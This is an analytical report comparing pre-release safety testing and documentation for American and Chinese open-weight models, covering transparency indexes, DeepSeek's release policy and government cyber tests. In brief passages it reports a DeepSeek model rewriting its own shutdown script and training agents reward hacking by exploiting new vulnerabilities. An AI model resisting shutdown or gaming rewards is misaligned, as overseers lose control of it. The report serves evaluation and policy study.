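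This is a good argument for testing Beam less thoroughly than Kimi K3.1 Pro, but not for skipping the tests. The index combines many abilities, but Reflection concentrated on coding and agent tasks, the ones closest to hacking. The argument also won't hold for long if Reflection catches up as it intends. Reflection says it aims to build superintelligence and make it accessible to everyone (Reflection AI's *Research*), so it will need a working test programme before its models reach the frontier.

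### Belief in open access

Reflection argues that openness keeps the power of advanced AI from a small group. Turing Post points out that an investor's March 2025 announcement of Reflection's funding didn't mention openness, which had become central to the company's pitch by October. The change doesn't make the argument wrong, but it suggests that commercial reasons also mattered.

Nous Research treats many refusals as a fault. For Hermes 4, it built RefusalBench, a test that generally gives models higher scores for answering requests that other models refuse. In a few categories, such as harm to children, models score higher for refusing. A company with this view has more reason to publish dangerous-capability scores, because it isn't relying on refusals to keep the model safe.

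NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter from July 2026, argues more broadly that open models let many teams find and fix flaws, and give defenders tools as good as the attackers'. It also accepts that developers lose control of weights once they release them. *Beyond the Binary* concludes, more strictly, that developers should open a model only if there is credible evidence that its risks can be reduced effectively.

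These positions can be reconciled, because outside scrutiny works better when the developer publishes its own results first. Other researchers can then repeat the tests and look for what the developer missed. Reflection could start by publishing Beam's biology and hacking scores from before it added the safety model.

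## Using outside scorecards and knowing their limits

Scorecards can save readers a lot of work collecting and grading companies' documents. Two of the main ones include American developers of open-weight models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures how much 13 companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades how responsibly nine companies develop and release AI. Both judge a company mainly by one flagship model, which for most American developers is closed.

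### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The transparency index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern what goes into building a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and release, and 36 concern how people use it and what the company does after release.

Seven companies, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta and OpenAI, wrote their own reports. Wan and colleagues compiled the other six from public documents, with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored each indicator separately, agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then correct the record or disclose more, which raised the average score by 9.71 points. The extra disclosures are welcome, but a score therefore partly reflects how much effort a company put into replying.

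| Developer | Model scored in 2025 | Weights | 2024 score | 2025 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Open | 64 | 95 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Closed | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Closed | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Closed | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Open | 60 | 31 |
| Microsoft | Declined to take part | – | 62 | – |
| NVIDIA | Declined to take part | – | – | – |

The 2024 scores are widely published. The 2025 scores for Google, OpenAI and Meta are their 2024 scores minus the drops that Wan and colleagues report.

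The average fell from 58 to 41, but the test also became harder, with 55 new indicators and only nine unchanged ones, so the drop doesn't measure how much less companies disclosed. Meta's 29-point fall likewise reflects changes in both the company and the test. IBM's rise is more impressive because it came on the harder version. A search on 6 December 2026 found no later edition, so the latest scores still describe models that the companies chose as their flagships in May 2025.

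Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the five open-weight developers outscored the eight closed ones. Most of that lead comes from IBM. The open developers average 50 with IBM and about 39 without it, while the closed ones average about 35.

### How Amazon earned its 39 points

For each indicator, Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report* gives the company's answer, the score and the reason for the score. Amazon earned 6 points for what went into Nova Premier, 15 for the model itself and 18 for what happens after release. Many of those 18 points are for ordinary product documents, such as a use policy and advice to customers.

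Only six of the 100 indicators deal directly with testing for risks or setting limits on them, and none of the six is only about severe harm.

| Indicator | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lists the risks considered | 1 | The list includes CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research |
| Gives results for those risks | 0 | Amazon gave results for two of its five categories |
| Publishes code and prompts to repeat the risk tests | 0 | Amazon publishes neither |
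| Names outside evaluators, with the terms of their work | 0 | Amazon named them and said it paid them, but left out the terms |
| Discloses who it contracted to evaluate risks | 1 | The list includes METR and Nemesys |
| States its risk thresholds | 1 | Amazon's framework describes them |

The zero for results is surprising, because Amazon had published Nova Premier's scores on biology, chemistry and hacking tests. Amazon lost the point because the rule requires results for most of the risks on the company's own list, and it had no figures for fairness, robustness or privacy. It could have earned the point by listing fewer risks, or by publishing figures for harmful content, fairness and privacy, even with no biology test.

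Companies can also earn points by admitting that they don't do something. Amazon got one for stating that it doesn't coordinate evaluations with any government body. The same rule applies to eight indicators on outside evaluation, safeguards, protection against theft and risk thresholds. A company that admitted to having none of these would score eight out of eight, while Amazon, which has most of them, scored five.

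Giving points for admissions is reasonable in a transparency index, since an admission gives the public useful information, but it makes the total score a poor measure of safety. Amazon also earned a point for listing its safeguards, including one meant to make models resist malicious fine-tuning. It got no point on the separate indicator for showing that its safeguards work.

### The AI Safety Index

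The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. Its staff collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent companies a 35-question survey, which OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and two others answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, using 37 indicators in six domains. Each expert decided how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the domain grades.

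| Domain | Indicators | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Current harms | 9 | C | C | D− |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | C+ | C | C− |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | C | C− | D+ |
| Information sharing | 10 | B− | B− | D+ |
| Overall score, out of 4.3 | 37 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 |
| Overall grade | | C | C | D+ |
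| Grade in the winter 2025 edition | | C+ | C | D |

The institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two, on safety incidents and military use. Small changes in the letter grades don't mean much. For example, OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C, but its score is only 0.02 below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+, and one passage of the report still gives it a C+.

Dangerous-capability testing falls under risk assessment, which is only one of the six domains. If Meta had an A there instead of a D+, its overall score would rise by at most

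(4.0 − 1.3) ÷ 6 = 0.45

to about 1.77, a C−. The other domains include matters such as whistleblowing, user privacy and whether the company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. These are worth knowing about, but a reader who wants to know whether a company tested an open model for biological risk should skip the overall grade. Because the individual experts' grades and weights are private, nobody outside can work out how much any one test contributed.

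### High on one index, low on the other

Eight companies appear in both indexes.

| Company | Transparency score, 2025 | Safety score, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 2.66 |
| Google | 41 | 2.01 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 2.28 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 0.47 |
| Meta | 31 | 1.32 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0.87 |
| Mistral | 18 | 0.33 |
| xAI | 14 | 0.65 |

The two orders are fairly similar. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, uses the difference d between each company's two ranks:

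ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 18) ÷ (8 × 63) ≈ 0.79

Some of this agreement is expected, because ten of the safety index's indicators cover information sharing. Still, the scores on the two indexes sometimes differ widely. DeepSeek scored one point higher than Meta on transparency but much lower on safety. It also scored more than twice as high as xAI on transparency but lower on safety. The two indexes covered different models and dates, so part of the gap may reflect changes over time.

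IBM is a better example for American open models, although the safety index doesn't cover it. The highest scores in the three parts of the transparency index were 34, 28 and 33, which add up to IBM's total of 95, so all three must be IBM's. IBM therefore missed only two of the 30 indicators about the model, and must have earned at least four of the six on risk testing and limits. But a company can satisfy those six by listing and measuring ordinary risks, such as bias and offensive language, and the main documents for IBM's later Granite 4.1 and 4.2 models report no dangerous-capability test.

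OpenAI, by contrast, earned at most three of the 34 points for disclosing what went into its model, but its study of gpt-oss is the most detailed test for severe risks that any American developer has published for an open model. The study couldn't raise OpenAI's transparency score because Wan and colleagues scored a different model, o3.

### Training-data summaries and unscored questionnaires

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, reviews the public summaries of training content that the EU requires. It grades each summary for transparency and usefulness, on criteria such as completeness, correctness and clarity. It reviews the sections on public, private, scraped, user and synthetic data separately.

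AIAL's *Amazon Nova 2* has "N/A" in place of every grade because the reviewers could not find a summary for Nova 2, a hosted model from December 2025. This is a good way to handle a missing document, and it matches the checklist's "none found". A top grade would show that a company described its data well, which could help a reader check a claim about filtering.

Some companies also fill in questionnaires that nobody scores. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), part of a voluntary reporting scheme, Amazon answered "Yes" when asked whether it provides information about the sources of its training data. But in the transparency index, Amazon earned only two of the 12 points for how it acquired data, and it told the researchers that it doesn't disclose its list of training datasets. Outside scorers are useful because they check how much a company discloses, even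 when their totals are hard to interpret.

### What the scorecards leave out

Neither index covers Reflection AI, Thinking Machines, Arcee or any of the other American startups that released open models in 2025 and 2026. Wan and colleagues exclude nonprofits such as Ai2, arguing that their practices naturally differ from those of for-profit companies. The Future of Life Institute chooses mainly companies with the most capable models, so it also leaves out Amazon, NVIDIA, Microsoft and IBM. The review by Paskov and colleagues is more useful for comparing open releases because it covers 37 families of open-weight models, but it checks only four practices.

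Companies can also stay out of the transparency index by declining to take part, although Wan and colleagues scored some that hadn't submitted a report. One company that declined told them that this kind of transparency isn't appropriate for a business that sells to other businesses. That is a weak excuse, since the three highest scorers all sell to other businesses. Another said its team was too busy, which is more plausible for a startup than for Microsoft or NVIDIA.

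Grading companies on their flagship models causes the most trouble for anyone interested in open weights. For the safety index's indicator on preventing the removal of safeguards through fine-tuning, the Future of Life Institute lists OpenAI, Google and Meta as protecting their frontier weights. It mentions gpt-oss, Gemma 4 and Llama 4 only as additional, less advanced models, and notes that Llama 4 has no tamper-resistant safeguards. NVIDIA released Nemotron 3 Ultra one day after the index's evidence cutoff. Four months after the cutoff, Meta published the weights of a version of Muse Spark, the model on which the experts had graded Meta.

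The fine-tuning indicator favours companies that keep their weights private, but the same index counts downloadable weights in a company's favour under user privacy, since people can run the model on their own machines. Openness alone doesn't explain why Mistral, a French company that releases open-weight models, got the lowest score. Mistral could have published a safety framework and answered the survey without closing its models, but it did neither.

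Both indexes depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. The institute accepts that it can't always tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are true. It therefore uses indicators with enough public evidence to tell companies apart. This is sensible, but it gives companies little credit for good work they keep private. Wan and colleagues note that outsiders often lack the detail to repeat the tests that companies disclose.

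### Using a score with the eight-item checklist

The most useful parts of a scorecard are the notes and links behind each score. A reader should first check which model the scorers looked at and when, then follow the notes and links to the original documents.

| Checklist item | Transparency index | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous domains tested | Risk results | Dangerous-capability evaluations |
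| Tests with refusals removed | Results before and after safeguards | How testers drew out capabilities |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | No specific indicator | No specific indicator |
| Data filtering | Data processing methods | No specific indicator |
| Tested durability of safeguards | No specific indicator | Protection against fine-tuning, mostly for closed models |
| Outside review | Outside evaluators and their terms | Outside testing and independent review |
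| A stated release rule | Risk thresholds | Risk analysis and evaluation |
| Arrangements after release | Bug bounty and incident reporting | Bug bounty and incident reporting |

Outside scorecards have gaps in the items that matter most for open weights. A company could get a perfect transparency score without ever fine-tuning its model to be harmful to test its safety.

A score alone should not raise any of the checklist's marks. It also doesn't count as outside review, because the scorers read documents and did not test the model for dangerous capabilities. If a scorecard leads to a test report that covers the open model, the reader can mark that report in the usual way.

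For example, the report behind Amazon's 39 points names METR and Nemesys as evaluators of Nova Premier, so a reader can look for those names in Ergo's two model cards and on the evaluators' websites.

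## Comparing American with Chinese safety documentation

DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba, which make the leading Chinese open-weight models, are not known to have published any severe-risk test as thorough as OpenAI's study of gpt-oss. But that study is unusual among American releases too, and a search found no severe-risk results published with several of them. Governments that tested Chinese models have produced some of the best public evidence about them. It is not established whether buyers pay attention to any of this safety evidence.

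### How far apart the models are

A fair comparison of safety documentation starts with capability, because more capable models need more evidence of safety. Raschka estimated in December 2026 that the best Chinese open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models, and that the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind them. Ergo trails Kimi by 84 days.

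Raschka used general benchmark scores, and other methods give longer delays. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, Ahmed (2026) says Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

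No American open model is as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro, so its safety documentation cannot be compared with that of an equally capable American model. Willison was testing it by 23 October 2026, but a search on 6 December found no safety document for it from Moonshot. This gap matters more than a similar one would for a small model like Phi-4.

### What Chinese rules ask for

Chinese regulation focuses on the content AI services provide to the public. Webster (2026) explains in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the main rules on generative AI, from 2023, commit the state to "equal emphasis on development and security". A company must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before it opens a service that could influence public opinion.

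TC260-003, a Chinese technical document from 2024, sets out how to test a generative AI service. Testers need at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, on matters such as subversion and discrimination, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. They also need at least 500 questions that it should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those.

Like other refusal tests, this one measures whether a model declines prohibited requests, not what it is capable of. A model with no hacking ability could fail it by discussing prohibited political events. A dangerous-capability test measures whether an answer would work, regardless of whether it is permitted.

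The duty also applies to the public service, not to the weights. All four companies must meet it because they run services in China. DeepSeek has published an explanation of how its models work and how it trains them, which it presents as protecting users' "right to know". The explanation is useful to the public, but it is not a risk report.

China's voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, mentions weapons knowledge and loss of control. But according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, regulators in practice still focus mainly on information security and content, and the leading Chinese labs generally treat safety as compliance rather than a research priority. Several people told Asia Society that American limits on computing power leave the labs with fewer resources for testing. That may hold for large human trials, but a biology quiz requires very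 few resources.

The rules could change. In July 2026, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance the two.

### What the Chinese developers have published

SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, counted safety disclosures for 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the firm could match published safety results to 31 of them. Nine of the 31 had results by launch day. Results for the other 22 (71%) came out after launch, too late for the first people who downloaded those models.

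The count is a poor basis for comparing the two countries. It includes old models and companies such as ByteDance and Baidu that are not mainly known for open weights, and there is no equivalent count for American models. Counting every size and version of Granite, Phi and Nemotron since 2021 would probably also give a low percentage.

DeepSeek's best-known safety results are in the supplement to its peer-reviewed R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025. They were DeepSeek's first published safety evaluation, according to Longterm Wiki's *DeepSeek Warns of Jailbreak Risks in Open-Source AI Models*. DeepSeek found that open models, including R1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, were particularly vulnerable to prompts that get around refusals. The company deserves credit for publishing an unflattering result, but these were content-safety tests, and they appeared eight months after the weights.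 Peer reviewers don't normally rerun a company's tests, so peer review isn't the same as outside testing.

DeepSeek may have done more in private. DIGITIMES, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reports that the company had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks, but gives no details of what the evaluation covered or when it took place.

DeepSeek reported that a later model, V4.1-Flash, scored 88.1 on CyberGym, a cybersecurity test, ahead of every rival with a listed score (TNW's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*). The score appears in a table of capabilities, next to academic and programming tests, but it is also evidence of how dangerous the model could be. DeepSeek's technical report also describes reward hacking during training, in which agents earned rewards in ways the developers hadn't intended and occasionally used newly published vulnerabilities.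 A developer that sees this behavior should test for offensive hacking before releasing the weights.

### DeepSeek's new release policy

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on severe risks. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes it as the first such Chinese policy written specifically for open weights. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and DeepSeek rates a model separately for each.

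| Tier | Capability in one risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the leading closed ones | Analysis against "red lines", measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | The same approval, plus a documented safety margin below the red lines |

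DeepSeek requires separate approval for the hosted service and the weights. It also rates each area individually because a model with mediocre average scores can still be unusually good at hacking. Liu (2026) adds in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the company distinguishes a model's ability to deceive people from its tendency to do so, which is a sensible reason to test both.

Every DeepSeek model considered for open release must undergo tests without "service-level safeguards", the filters on DeepSeek's own servers, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). The model's trained refusals would remain and could still lower its scores. Neither ChinaTechNews nor TechNode mentions a requirement for adversarial fine-tuning.

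A recent outside test shows why removing the filters is still worthwhile. Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with the provider's guardrails on and 40% of the time without them. Testing only with the guardrails on would have understated the problem by more than a factor of three.

DeepSeek's risk management policy relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits, and the company doesn't commit to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the ethics committee has at least seven members from DeepSeek's own teams, including model, product and operations. The committee can invite outside experts but doesn't have to. The L1 tier becomes more permissive each time anyone releases a stronger open model.

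V4.1-Flash would be a good test of the policy. It leads its listed rivals on a hacking benchmark, which makes it a candidate for at least L2 in cyberattacks, and perhaps L3, depending on which closed models DeepSeek uses for comparison. DeepSeek promises that future model cards will state which risks it evaluated and why it decided to publish. A card that gives only that statement, without scores, will be marked "claimed".

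### Tests by governments and Chinese institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI jointly tested the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot had opened the hosted version on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The agencies found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations (TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*). Refusals therefore can't explain many of the model's failures, which makes the capability results more informative.

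The agencies also turned off the system-level safeguards of the American closed models, which made the comparison with K3 fairer. They ran fewer tests on K3 than on the others because of how they had to host it, so their estimate of its overall ability is less certain.

CAISI separately assessed the capabilities, security and safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.2. It used both its own tests and Z.ai's reported results, and any rating of the model should distinguish between the two.

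Chinese institutes test domestic models too, though not always for severe risks. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory assessed about 20 Chinese and Western models in a report of roughly 100 pages, and its findings resembled those of Western labs, according to the newsletter Import AI. The laboratory found that no model crossed its red lines, but it couldn't rule out that most of the models needed extra precautions for biological and chemical risks.

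The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, has run a safety benchmark since April 2024. The first version included topics such as a model's desire for power, but by early 2025 an update reported only on hallucination, the tendency to make things up (ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*). The 2026 round is broader again and includes an assessment of how autonomously AI can write code (ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*). *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes another state-led benchmark, which addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations.

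### The four developers on the checklist

A dash means the item is undecided. Work by outsiders counts only under outside review.

| Item | DeepSeek | Moonshot, Kimi K3 | Z.ai, GLM-5.2 and 5.3 | Alibaba, Qwen4-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous domains tested | Claimed, a cybersecurity score for V4.1-Flash | – | – | – |
| Tests with refusals removed | – | – | – | – |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | – | – | – | – |
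| Data filtering | – | – | – | – |
| Tested durability of safeguards | Reported with method and result for R1, against hostile prompts only | – | – | – |
| Outside review | Reviewed by outsiders for loss of control | Reviewed by outsiders for cybersecurity | Reviewed by outsiders for biology and cybersecurity | – |
| A stated release rule | Claimed, since December 2026 | – | – | – |
| Arrangements after release | – | – | – | – |

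Moonshot's technical report on K3 could fill in some of the entries marked with a dash. K3's model card doesn't disclose the training datasets or how the company collected them, according to NVIDIA, which also offers the model. Z.ai helped write the risk-management proposal by Tse and colleagues, but that isn't evidence that it applied the proposed rules to its own releases.

### Whether American open models are better documented

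The pairs below match models by date, scores or size, because comparing gpt-oss with a typical Qwen release would greatly exaggerate the American lead.

| Pair | Matched on | American developer's severe-risk tests | Chinese developer's severe-risk tests | Outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek R1 | Similar biology scores, 2025 | Biology and hacking, after adversarial fine-tuning | Content safety only in *Nature* | SecureBio, on both |
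| Inkling and Kimi K3 | Release in July 2026 | Claimed, with refusals removed and after fine-tuning | – | Four groups named for Inkling; UK AISI and CAISI for K3 |
| Beam and GLM-5.2 | Nearly equal programming scores | – | – | CAISI, on GLM-5.2 |
| Granite 4.2 30B and Qwen3.8-27B | Size | None found | – | – |

The American developer clearly published more in the first pair and claims more in the second, but has no visible lead in the other two. OpenAI's open models are therefore better documented than their Chinese counterparts, and Thinking Machines' probably are too, but this doesn't hold for American developers as a group.

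Safety grades that cover more than documentation don't divide neatly by country. The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 AI Safety Index put Meta and xAI in the same tier as the Chinese companies Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The July 2026 edition gave failing grades to one company each from America, China and Europe, and the institute called inadequate safety a global problem.

Government testing partly reverses the expected American advantage in documentation. CAISI publishes assessments of Chinese models, but its agreements with American developers do not provide for publishing the results. Someone choosing between Beam and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 can read a government report only on GLM-5.2. The American government has an interest in finding fault with Chinese products, so British involvement in the K3 test makes that result more convincing.

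### Whether safety documents help to sell models

American companies publish risk reports partly to support fundraising, according to Sarah Sun of the Singapore nonprofit AI Governance Exchange, cited by DIGITIMES. Chinese companies tend to keep such information private because they fear damaging market confidence. Sun's American examples are OpenAI and Anthropic, whose main products are closed. Investors may value these reports for reasons that customers don't share.

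Chinese developers do not seem to have lost much business because of their thin safety documents. On 30 November 2026, a headline in Yicai, the business news outlet that published Liu's article, put weekly calls to Chinese models at nine times those to foreign ones. Calls are an imperfect measure because cheap models attract heavy automated use, and the figure doesn't show what customers checked before choosing a model.

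Governments have rejected DeepSeek mostly over concerns about how it handles data. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* reports that Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea blocked the app or banned it from government devices for this reason. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) describes a wave of regulatory scrutiny alongside the company's global surge. A buyer who runs the weights on private servers doesn't have to send DeepSeek any data, so these bans are weak evidence about demand for safer open models.

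A developer's nationality can also matter more to a buyer than any test result. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) treats advanced Chinese AI as a threat to American national security, and a buyer who agrees may avoid Kimi however well Moonshot documents it. By contrast, Sina News' *美国AI业界人士：中国开放模型更有利于维护AI安全* (2026) relays a report that a growing number of people in the American AI industry think Chinese open-weight models are better for safety than closed ones. That argument is based on openness, so it would apply equally to Ergo or Nemotron.

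IBM sells Granite partly on its documentation of copyright, management and file authenticity, which corporate buyers can connect directly to lawsuits or security breaches. Dangerous-capability tests mostly concern harm to people outside the buyer's company, so buyers have less reason to pay for them unless a regulator, an insurer or a large customer requires them. A public tender that required biology and hacking scores, or a contract lost for lack of them, would be good evidence that safety testing helps sell models.

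In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) argues that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern. If DeepSeek applies its new policy and publishes the results, American developers that rely on a reputation for safety will need to show their own scores.

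## Whether the push for American open models spread or thinned pre-release safety work

More American developers said they had tested open-weight models for severe risks after July 2025 than before, but it is unclear whether a larger share did so. The answer depends partly on what Amazon and a few others put in their model cards. There is also little evidence that federal encouragement led developers to run the tests they did.

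### What each answer would predict

The push for open models could have spread safety work and thinned it at the same time. If it spread the work, more developers would be running each kind of test on the checklist. If it thinned the work, a smaller share of releases would have been tested, or individual developers would be testing less thoroughly than before.

In an invented example, three developers release open models one year, and two of them test for dangerous capabilities. The next year, eight developers release models and three run the tests. The number of developers that test has risen from two to three, but the share has fallen:

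2 ÷ 3 ≈ 67%

3 ÷ 8 ≈ 38%

Advocates can truthfully cite the rise and critics the fall. The number of developers that release models without these tests has risen from one to five. This increase may matter most, because any of the five could have released a model with a dangerous capability that nobody looked for. It matters less if their models are small and weak.

The result also depends on whether one counts developers or models. OpenAI ran adversarial fine-tuning on only the larger of its two gpt-oss models, so a count of developers would include OpenAI, but a count of models would include only one of the two.

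### The marks together

In the table, N means none found, C claimed, M reported with method and result, and R reviewed or reproducible by outsiders. A dash means the item is undecided. Where parts of an item received different marks, the table gives the highest, except for IBM's outside review, which is marked N because the auditors examined the company's management system and not the model's dangers.

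| Model | Released | Dangerous domains | Refusals removed | Adversarial fine-tuning | Data filtering | Durability | Outside review | Release rule | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Phi-4 | January 2025 | N | N | N | C | C | N | N | – |
| Google Gemma 3 | March 2025 | C | – | – | C | – | – | C | C |
| Ai2 OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 | March and November 2025 | – | – | – | R | – | – | – | – |
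| Meta Llama 4 | April 2025 | C | – | – | C | – | – | C | C |
| OpenAI gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | R | R | R | M | M | R | C | N |
| Arcee Trinity Large | January 2026 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Google Gemma 4 | April 2026 | C | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| IBM Granite 4.1 and 4.2 | April and August 2026 | N | N | N | C | C | N | N | C |
| NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | N | N | N | C | N | N | C | C |
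| Thinking Machines Inkling | July 2026 | C | C | C | – | – | C | C | C |
| Meta Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | C | – | – | – | – | – | C | – |
| Reflection Beam | October 2026 | – | – | – | C | – | – | C | C |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | – | – | – | – | – | – | C | – |

Most of the marks for data filtering are for general clean-up, not the removal of dangerous scientific information. Microsoft's and IBM's marks for durability cover only resistance to hostile prompts, not to changes in the weights.

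Four of these developers released a model before the federal AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, and ten released one after it. Google and Meta had at least claimed a dangerous-capability test before the plan. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Thinking Machines did so afterwards. The undecided developers could raise both shares:

Before: 2 ÷ 4 = 50%, or up to 3 ÷ 4 = 75%

After: 4 ÷ 10 = 40%, or up to 8 ÷ 10 = 80%

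These ranges overlap so much that the share could have risen or fallen. One qualifying test from Amazon, Reflection or Arcee would bring the later figure to 50%, but Google's statement about Gemma 4 may refer only to content-safety tests, which would reduce the lower end to 30%. The groups are also small and incomplete. For example, IBM's Granite 3.3, released before the plan, has no marks here.

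The number of developers that claimed no test was one or two before the plan and between two and six after it, so it didn't fall and probably rose.

The best evidence that safety work spread is in the two columns that matter most for open weights, which record whether a developer tested a model with refusals removed or after adversarial fine-tuning. Two of the later developers have a mark in these columns, while none of the four earlier ones do. Only OpenAI published its scores from these tests.

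### The same developer before and after

Google's disclosure became thinner, but the decline started before the Action Plan. Google published hacking scores for Gemma 2 in 2024 but not for Gemma 3 in March 2025. It made a broader claim about its testing of Gemma 4, so it may have run more tests, but that claim is the only evidence.

Meta's claims also became broader, because its framework added loss of control to the risks it covers between the releases of Llama 4 and Muse Spark Open. The Muse Spark Open announcement describes the tests in less detail than the Llama 4 card did, but that would suggest that safety work had thinned only if the Muse Spark Open card were equally vague.

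Amazon has no earlier open model in the table, so the best comparison is with its hosted models. Krishna and colleagues reported severe-risk tests of Nova Premier in July 2025, and Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) did the same for Nova 2.0 Lite. In a questionnaire for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Amazon writes that it tests its Nova models against its risk thresholds and adds safeguards before deploying any model that reaches one. Amazon doesn't mention open weights in that answer.

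Amazon's announcement compares Ergo with other models on 12 benchmarks, none of which measures safety. Searches in early December 2026 found no separate safety report. If the two model cards also contain no dangerous-capability results, Amazon will have published less about the safety of a model it can't withdraw than about that of two weaker models it could have withdrawn. That would be the clearest case of an American developer thinning its pre-release safety work.

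IBM's safety reporting thinned during 2026 when it left content-safety scores out of the results table for Granite 4.2, though such scores are weak evidence about dangerous capabilities. This report's table lists no earlier open releases from OpenAI, NVIDIA or the three startups for comparison.

### Newcomers and established developers

Established companies are much more likely than startups to have a published risk framework. METR's list of twelve includes six of the seven established companies in the table, all except IBM, and none of the three startups. The list may leave out newer policies.

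Developers with a framework did not always publish a test. NVIDIA has a framework, but the searches found no severe-risk test of Nemotron 3 Ultra. Thinking Machines isn't on METR's list but claims more of the relevant tests than any established developer except OpenAI. Its founder, Mira Murati, used to be OpenAI's chief technology officer, so the methods may have spread with people who changed jobs, though this is a guess based on one company.

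The table's entries for the other two startups are mostly undecided. Prime Intellect, Nous Research, Deep Cogito and Essential AI also released open models but have no marks in the table, so one good example from Thinking Machines can't represent startups in general.

Startups may have less money for testing. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open-weight developers struggle to raise capital because they give the weights away. Tight funding could explain why a developer has no trial with human participants, but not why it has no question-and-answer test, which costs much less to run.

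### The most capable releases and the rest

More capable models need more testing, so their safety documents should score highest. Amazon's comparison allows a rough ranking of five recent American models by capability. AI SWE is Amazon's own software-engineering test, with tasks the company kept out of Ergo's training data. Terminal-Bench 4.0 tests coding agents, and FrontierML tests machine-learning skills.

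| Model | AI SWE | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | FrontierML | Mark for dangerous domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ergo | 65.4 | 46.2 | 24.5 | – |
| Inkling 2 Small | 51.3 | 12.9 | 8.8 | Not marked |
| Muse Spark Open | 28.1 | 5.1 | 2.3 | C |
| Beam | 26.4 | 4.5 | 4.1 | – |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 4.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | N |

The least is known about the two most capable models. Ergo scored about nine times as high as Muse Spark Open on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and nearly four times as high on FrontierML as GPT-5.5, a hosted OpenAI model from earlier in 2026. Amazon's risk framework has a threshold for automated AI research, so the FrontierML result alone is a good reason to test Ergo in that domain.

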